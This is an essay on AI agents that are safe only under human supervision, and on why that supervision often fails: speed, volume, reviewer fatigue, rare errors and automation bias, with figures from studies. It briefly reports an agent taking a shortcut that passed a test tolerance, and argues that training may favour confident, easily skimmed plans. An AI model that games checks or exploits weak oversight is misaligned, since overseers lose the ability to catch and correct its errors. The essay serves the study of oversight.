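# AI Tools That Need Constant Supervision, in Places Where Supervision Is Impractical

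## What it means for an AI tool to depend on supervision

Many AI tools are safe only if a person supervises them. A driver has to keep looking at the road while the car steers, a doctor has to read the scan as well as the software's finding, and a programmer has to approve a command before it runs. Developers assume this supervision when they judge a tool safe to release. In practice the person may be busy, unqualified or somewhere else, and then the developer's judgement doesn't apply to the way the tool is being used.

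ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, is a clear example of a tool that depends on supervision. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. This one browsed websites, ran code and acted inside accounts where the user had logged in. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI assured users that they were "always in control". The agent would ask permission before an action with real consequences, such as a purchase, and the user could interrupt it or take over its browser at any point. Some tasks, such as sending email, required the user to watch. The company's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, added that these safeguards did not remove all risk and that monitoring the agent remained important. Yet users could also schedule a task to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning, and it could then run with nobody watching.

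OpenAI has since replaced the product with ChatGPT Work. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) repeats the assurance that "You remain in control" and also describes a feature that keeps projects moving while the user is away from computer and phone. The user's control mostly consists of deciding beforehand what the agent may access and when it must ask, which is real control but different from watching it work. As a second safeguard, OpenAI has added an AI model that reviews some important actions before they happen.

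The designed-for use of a tool is the use its developer assumed when judging it safe, including how closely people would check it. The actual use is what people do with it in practice.

### Before, during and after the act

Supervision is any arrangement in which a person can notice and correct an AI system's errors. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the word to cover two activities that laws and standards often treat as one. Control prevents failures through operational measures taken before or while a system runs. Oversight mostly detects failures and arranges for their repair, through later review or policy. Detecting a failure does not undo it, so an auditor who finds a mistaken payment still has to get the money back.

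A person can supervise an AI system by approving an action before the system takes it, monitoring the system while it works, or auditing the results and records afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. But someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A person monitoring the system can stop an error before it spreads, but has to understand the work as fast as it happens. Auditing allows more time but comes too late to stop an irreversible action. A request for approval also comes too late if the agent has already taken such an action when it asks.

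The usual terms for the person's role come partly from weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select targets and deliver force without a command, but an operator oversees it and can override it. Singh (2025) compares two modes of the Patriot air-defence missile system, one of each kind. The system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement in semi-automatic mode, and fires unless the operator intervenes in automatic mode.

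"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, inattention or absence holds up the action unless someone approves it by reflex, whereas with a human on the loop, the action goes ahead. Many writers use the terms more loosely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, observes that "human in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement, a standard a person could meet without being able to stop anything.

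Approving each action is impractical when an AI agent plans and acts across a long task. An agent that stops at every step has lost most of its use, so developers require approval only for selected actions and rely on monitoring or audits for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" in such tasks, which is a little too strong, since a user can insist on approving every step.

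### What a supervisor needs

A person's presence settles very little by itself. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, and they set four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge.** The user understands what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- **Observation.** The user can see and interpret what the system is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
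- **Control.** The user can direct the system, for example by limiting its access to data or forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention.** The user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before an error grows.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they studied still put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

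*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar list of what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the standing to step in, and some way to change what happens. It calls approval without these "largely formal". The overlap between the two lists suggests that a practical way to examine any promise of human review is to ask which of these things a particular reviewer has on an ordinary working day.

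### Five ways supervision becomes impractical

**The system acts too fast.** Manheim and Homewood use a fuel-injector pump as an example of automation too quick for human oversight. The pump is safe anyway, because engineers can define in advance every situation in which its limits must hold. They can't do this for an agent that accepts open-ended requests, so its users must follow its intermediate actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes these actions as appearing faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. By the time a user has understood one wrong assumption, the agent may have built several further steps on it.

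**It produces too much.** Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a 7,230-word log that takes about half an hour to read. The user can read the log at any pace, but half an hour is too long to spend checking two city names, and a user who has to do that might as well have looked up the answer.

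**The work exceeds the reviewer's expertise.** In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies. The agent instead used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's procedure, and their lead called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer who did not know the laboratory's method could have read the same record and missed the error. Experienced people can have this problem too. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

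**Nobody is present.** OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) advertises agents that run in the cloud and "keep working even when you're not". ChatGPT Work can use incoming messages to update documents and share the changes with a team while its user is away. Someone can still check the documents the next morning, but colleagues may have acted on them by then.

**Some supervisors have no power to stop the tool.** Some organisations have a person approve decisions that the computer has in effect already made. Manheim and Homewood write that such people are there "to check a box", in a system that wasn't designed to respect their judgement. Passi and Singh borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for these people, who absorb the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

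A single deployment can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may not help with another. For example, slowing an agent down gives a qualified reviewer time to think, but it won't help a reviewer who does not know what to look for.

### Watching, being on call, and neither

Car makers have had to specify how much they expect of the driver, and their scheme is useful for many other tools. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Three of these levels show the distinctions that matter here.

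At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise whenever the system is on. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the driver must be ready to take over with or without warning. One example is lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control in a traffic jam.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is engaged, and the person may stop watching the road. If the system malfunctions or leaves the conditions it was designed for, it hands back control with some notice, so an inattentive driver has time to prepare. It still needs a person available to take over, whom the standard calls the "fallback-ready user".

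CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 4 system never relies on a driver as its fallback, with or without warning. Within its design limits, it needs no one to watch it or be on call. Those limits may be narrow, so a Level 4 vehicle may not be able to drive everywhere.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level of driving automation by the role the designers intend the user to play. A Level 2 car remains Level 2 if its driver falls asleep, because this changes how the car is used but not how it was designed to be used.

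The comparison also applies to software agents, though imperfectly. An agent that requires its user to watch while it sends email needs Level 2 supervision. One that works alone and stops to ask before a purchase is closer to Level 3. Unlike a car on a motorway, it can often wait until its user comes back, but this helps only if it stops at the right moment. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for permission before consequential actions, so the safeguard depended partly on the model's judgment of which actions needed permission. An agent that completes consequential work overnight without pausing for anyone is being used at Level 4, whether or not its developer has shown that it can work unsupervised.

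### The argument in premises

The case against deploying a supervision-dependent tool where supervision is impractical has a simple form:

1. The tool is unsafe without review.
2. The claim that the tool is safe counts on review.
3. In this setting, review does not happen or does not work.
4. Therefore the claim that the tool is safe fails in this setting.

To show that a tool is unsafe without review, someone has to run it on the tasks in question without anyone stepping in, and record how often it causes harm and how serious the harm is. Success rates from supervised use can mislead, because people may have corrected the tool's errors. This is one reason to report how often people intervened, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends.

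A developer's published documents show whether its safety claim depends on human review. For ChatGPT agent, it partly does. OpenAI listed user confirmation and active watching among its safeguards, but it had also trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers and ran automated monitoring for hidden instructions planted by attackers. If those other measures were enough, removing the reviewer would reduce safety only slightly, and the size of the reviewer's contribution can be calculated.

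Evidence that review fails has to come from actual use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes experiments that plant an error and measure whether the person detects it, and how detection changes with fatigue and the number of agents being supervised. The presence of an approval button doesn't show that review works. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but they ask for a substantive argument that the particular system achieves it. It seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the reviewer to call a tool safe, since they are making the claim.

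The argument still has some force even if nobody has tested the tool without supervision. If the case for the tool's safety depends on review and no review is happening, then nobody has shown that the tool is safe in that setting. Proof that the tool does serious harm unsupervised would show that the claim of safety is false there, rather than just unsupported.

Better models make fewer errors, which weakens the premise that the tool is unsafe without review. But Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. Their argument strengthens the premise that review does not work. Which effect is greater will depend on the tool and on how bad its remaining errors are.

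The conclusion depends on the setting. The same agent may be acceptable for a programmer who reads every change and unacceptable on a nightly schedule. A developer can redesign the tool so that an unreviewed error does little damage. An organisation can give a qualified reviewer the time to inspect the work and the authority to halt it, or it can decline to deploy the tool. Human Rights Watch wanted states to take that last course with fully autonomous weapons. Its proposed ban also covered weapons with an operator "on the loop" whose supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

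## How much safety a human reviewer adds

The following formula gives the residual harm H of a supervised tool, which is the expected harm left after all checks have done their work:

H = N × p × h × (1 − r × d × s)

N is the number of actions the system takes, p is the chance that any one of them is harmful, and h is the average harm a harmful action does if nobody stops it. Their product is the expected harm without a reviewer. The part in brackets describes the reviewer: r is the share of harmful actions the reviewer looks at, d is the share of those the reviewer recognises as harmful, and s is the share of the recognised ones the reviewer stops in time.

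Because r, d and s multiply, the share of harm a reviewer prevents can't exceed the smallest of the three. Someone who reads everything and recognises 90% of harmful actions, but can stop only one in ten of those before it takes effect, prevents 9% of the harm. Moderate weaknesses also compound, so a reviewer at 80% on all three factors prevents about half the harm. Improving a factor that is already high adds little. If a reviewer sees only 30% of harmful actions but can stop every one they recognise, raising detection from 90% to 99% increases the share of harm prevented from 27% to just under 30%.

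### What the factors look like in practice

Software companies keep records from which r can be estimated. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. About half were approved without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may or may not have read it carefully, so the share that somebody really examined probably lies between 21% and 68%. Human review can be rarer still where one developer runs many agents. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate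 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of pull requests from operators of agent fleets.

The company's code did not visibly get worse, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Perhaps the AI's changes were harmless more often, or perhaps automated reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, caught what people no longer looked for. Human review may also never have caught much. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, so it rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

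For d and s the best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew where the errors were. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the checks supplied with the task. This gave 71 usable cases:

- In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond what the task required.
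- In 35, this produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.
- In 30, the participant understood the evidence, and in 26 of those also fixed the defect.

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. In the formula, d was about 45% and s nearly 90%, so defects survived mostly because participants didn't recognise the problem. Participants were also poor judges of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it survived, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

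### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten (0.1%) are harmful. A person reviews all 10,000 and can stop any of them in time. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful actions, one gets through each day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent recognised only 13.6% of harmful actions. At that rate, eight or nine would get through each day.

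At 30 seconds per action, reviewing everything takes about 83 hours a day, more than ten people can work in eight-hour shifts. Reviewers spend about nine hours reading for each harmful action they catch if they detect 90% of them, and about 61 hours if they detect 13.6%.

Few organisations will pay for that, so consider a single reviewer who gets through 960 actions in an eight-hour day. If these are a random sample, the reviewer sees about one of the ten harmful actions, and the other nine get through however careful the reading. If software can pick the 960 riskiest actions instead, and five of the ten harmful ones are among them, the same reviewer catches four or five. This is why r has to be the share of *harmful* actions reviewed, which good selection can make much larger than the share of all actions reviewed.

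Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In the example above, the extra review would occupy one full-time reviewer.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions interrupts about 100 of them a day to catch at most ten harmful ones. These interruptions slow the work, and they can also reduce safety by giving the organisation a reason to weaken the review.

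### Why a more reliable system may not leave less harm

A better system lowers p, the share of actions that are harmful, but the complacency that Passi and Singh describe lowers d, the share of those that the reviewer catches. If p is 1% and d is 90%, 0.10% of all actions are harmful and get through. If p falls to 0.1% and d falls to 10%, the figure is 0.09%, so making the system ten times as reliable reduces the harmful actions that get through by only a tenth.

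A smaller improvement can make things worse. With p at 0.5% and detection at 50%, 0.25% of actions are harmful and get through, two and a half times as many as with the original system. Once p is below 0.1%, the new system lets through fewer harmful actions than the old one even if nobody reviews it. The problem arises between these extremes, where the system is reliable enough that reviewers relax but still needs their review.

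The figures above are only illustrations, and detection need not fall this far. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that it may fall quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

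Reliability also affects N and h, because people give a more reliable system more work and more consequential work. If the number of actions triples, p has to fall by two thirds to keep the number of harmful actions the same.

### When the reviewer and the system make the same mistake

The detection rate, d, depends on both the reviewer and the kind of error. If a reviewer catches 90% of typing mistakes but 10% of wrong assumptions, and the system mostly makes wrong assumptions, then d is close to 10%.

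This becomes a serious problem when the reviewer judges the work by the system's own account of it. An agent that has misinterpreted a request will usually produce an explanation that fits the misinterpretation. The reviewer sees that the result follows from the explanation and approves it. The system's error has caused the reviewer's error, so the two aren't independent.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of explanations on 308 people answering hard factual questions with an AI model's help. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 21.8% of participants' answers were still right. Adding an explanation lowered this to 17.2%, while adding links to sources instead raised it to 31.8%. When the model was right, explanations raised correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations made people agree with the model more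 often whether it was right or wrong, whereas sources gave them something to check its answer against. Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and participants did better with those.

Programmers can make the same mistake even when they seem to be checking carefully. In one task set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants had to think of that test themselves, and in 23 of the 71 cases people did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the same agent to check its code. Reading a record of the agent's steps is not a reliable way to catch errors either. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant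 Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who read such a record missed small but consequential errors.

Combining checks also adds less safety when their errors are correlated. If two checks are independent, their miss rates multiply, so two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. Anthropic ran an automated check on the same dangerous commands that its testers saw, and it missed 116 of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only six. Commands that were hard for the software to recognise seem to have been hard for people too, and adding the testers raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

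### A reviewer with a limited capacity

So far d has stayed the same however many actions a person reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and asks how many of a coding agent's actions should go to a person. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more escalation. The reviewer's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of actions already sent for review:

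reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), for ℓ above C

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the load exceeds the reviewer's capacity, C. With C = 25, reliability falls to 60% at a load of 45 and 20% at a load of 65, then stays at 20% for higher loads.

A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low for escalation, or because it reached the reviewer when the reviewer was already tired. Lowering the threshold makes the former less likely and the latter more likely. The actions it adds to the queue are those the software considers least risky, and each of them uses up attention that a later, more dangerous action will need. Turan ran the model for three capacities:

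| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, sending every action to a human reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% through.

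This is a simulation, and the result follows largely from its assumptions. Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to real reviewers, and assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic. All the results come from the same 125 actions, which Turan selected to be difficult and labelled alone. Three AI personas, used in place of human raters to test those labels, agreed only moderately with each other. Even the number of actions counted as dangerous depends on the rater, since the "pragmatic" persona rated 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45.

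The percentages therefore aren't a sound basis for staffing decisions, but reviewer fatigue may matter more in ordinary use than in the simulation. About two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all actions in real work are harmless. If one reviewer with this fatigue curve reviewed 10,000 actions in a row, they would be at their least reliable for almost all of them and would miss about 80% of the harmful ones.

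Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues trained a system to divide image-classification tasks between an AI model and a person. In their performance curve, the person improves during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. A system that took the person's workload into account was more accurate than systems that treated human performance as constant. But Zhang and colleagues also simulated their human experts, using curves based on psychological research.

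### Whether real reviewers follow such a curve

Some reviewers do seem to get worse with each decision. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even their early rate was below the 20% that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer, so resting the reviewer would not achieve much.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* has data from a browser game in which people made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and more towards the end, much like the warm-up and decline that Zhang and colleagues assumed. However, the players were racing a clock, so the late errors may be due to haste. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them, which probably made detection easier than in real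 work.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of working professionals, contradicts the curve. It analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Their detection of cancer did not decline over 200 consecutive cases. They also became faster, and the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Under 1% of the women had cancer, so rarity alone doesn't make detection decline during a session.

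Earlier field studies had mixed results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe wartime radar operators whose detection dropped after 30 to 45 minutes, but also a later study of radar operators and one of airport baggage screeners that found no such drop. In Norwegian breast screening, the number of cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%. The radiologists could have become less ready to recall women rather than less attentive.

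Another possibility is that the total number of decisions is the wrong thing to count. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders about recommended care. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months. But with each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%, and acceptance was also lower where more of the reminders were repeats. Ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision, so acceptance is only a rough measure of attention. Still, the pattern suggests that attention suffers more from crowded and repeated reminders than from a large number of patients.

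The mammogram readers were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks, and reading was their whole task. A programmer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of other work has none of these advantages. These differences could explain why the mammogram readers' performance didn't decline and the other group's did, although no study has compared the two kinds of work directly. Turan's curve shouldn't be assumed for every reviewer, but it would be a worse mistake to assume that reviewers of agents perform like radiologists.

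An organisation can measure how much its own reviewers catch. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests planting errors in the normal queue. It also suggests having people examine past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the result with what reviewers catch under the usual workload. The report recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

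Such a test needs a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and reviewers at 83% miss almost three times as many errors as reviewers at 94%. The choice of errors matters too. Obvious planted mistakes will make d look better than it is. The most informative errors are ones the system has actually made, presented with its own explanation.

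## Why reviewers stop noticing errors, and what helps

Reviewers can miss errors because they have watched for too long, errors are rare, they have already seen the machine's answer, or they no longer follow what the machine is doing. Psychologists have studied each of these causes separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has lost track of the work.

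### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank white face one step every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements.

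Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports that a half-hour break restored performance completely. Warning participants of a period of special danger made no difference. A telephone message telling them to try harder sharply improved performance, but this may have been because the call interrupted a boring task. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, classify the call as an interruption and conclude that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

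Psychologists still disagree about why observers detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Observers may become worse at telling signals from other events, may want to be surer before reporting one, or may have lapses of attention. Greater caution reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, which helps researchers distinguish it from a loss of perception. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies in which growing caution and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, while a loss of perception did not. If the same is true of people who review AI systems, a reviewer late in a shift may still notice that a command looks odd but be less willing to stop it. An employer who reprimands reviewers for false alarms would make them even less willing.

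The clock test models some kinds of supervision better than others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Watching an agent's actions scroll past is like watching the clock, but answering an approval prompt is more like reading a medical image, because the prompt stays until someone responds. The fact that the images stay on screen may partly explain why the English mammogram readers did not get worse over 200 cases.

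### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People also miss rare things when they have unlimited time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, give up sooner and become more reluctant to report a target.

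Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

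The laboratory session also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on them. But this would more likely have made them less careful, and they did better in the laboratory than in the clinic. The result is also compatible with the steady performance of the English readers, because a reader's detection rate can stay the same all day even if rarity has already lowered it.

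Whether people spot a target seems to depend more on how rare that kind of target is than on how rare targets are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People reviewing an AI agent may therefore miss its most damaging errors, since each may be of a kind they have never seen. A more reliable system can also lower its reviewer's detection rate just by making errors rarer, even if the reviewer doesn't become complacent.

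### Accepting the machine's answer

The radar observers and baggage screeners had to find the signal themselves, but a person who reviews an AI system's work usually starts from its answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) distinguished following a wrong suggestion from missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. They linked complacency, which is insufficient checking of a machine that usually works, to having other tasks that compete for attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither instructions nor simple practice would remove them.

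Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people to test how they treat a chatbot's answers. The experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

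In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

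Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer in place of their own reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. The 79.8% probably overstates how often people surrendered, because the assistant's wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make unaided, and some participants would have given the same answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, but it is an average over all the puzzles, and participants consulted the assistant on only about half. If having the assistant available had no effect by itself, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

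Haste doesn't seem to explain the result. In the second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with no limit (74.6%).

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the work for managers, adds that deferring to AI can be rational when it is more accurate than the person. That is good advice for someone who wants the most right answers, but not for a safety reviewer, whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

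### Losing track of the work and the skill to do it

A person who only watches a machine may also stop understanding what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system that took over varying amounts of the decision-making. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it.

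Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term version of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. That leaves operators to do the tiring work of monitoring the machine and the difficult work of taking over when something unusual happens. But the machine now does the routine work that used to keep operators in practice, so an operator of an automated plant may need more training than one who runs the plant by hand.

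Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge of the task. Their judgement weakens, so they rely on the agent more. Newcomers may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success when training the next version. Training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which users examine even less.

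The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve agents' work without checking it closely | Studies and personal accounts of developers who use coding agents |
| People lose track of what the agent is doing | Research on older automation, and developers' reports that they feel distant from the code |
| Relying on AI weakens judgement and skill | Research on older automation, and studies of people using chatbots |
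| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to check | An inference from the way chatbots learn to flatter their users |

The direct evidence about agents is mostly about shortcuts that reviewers take. For example, experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. This shows that they are checking less, but they might still be able to check properly if they tried. To show that reviewers had lost the ability, a study would have to test the same people without the agent before and after months of supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed reduced brain connectivity, but that could just mean that writing with a chatbot takes less effort.

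One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to supervise, but it does not show that supervisors get worse at the task. A lasting decline is plausible, and there is evidence for it in medicine, but for agents it remains mostly a prediction.

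### Breaks, rotation and forced delays

Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the vigilance decrement, though they took up about a tenth of the working time. Rotating reviewers has the same purpose, and the clock test suggests turns of about half an hour. Rotation need not waste much time if reviewers have other useful work between turns. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that one of the rotating tasks should be the same work without AI, so that reviewers also keep in practice. Breaks and rotation help only if reviewers get worse during a session, and even a rested reviewer will miss rare errors.

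Researchers have had much less success with rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several attempts that failed to remove the effect:

- making people wait before they could answer
- using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at
- splitting the image in two and showing one half at a time
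- filming people as they searched, which improved detection overall but did not help with rare targets in particular

Having two people search gave mixed results and roughly doubles the cost. Forced waiting failed, which matters for software agents because a countdown before the "approve" button becomes active is an obvious safeguard to try. A countdown makes people spend longer on the prompt, but they may not use the time to look for errors.

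### Making people think before they approve

A more demanding approach is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, along with designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so staff who can choose their own tools will probably avoid them.

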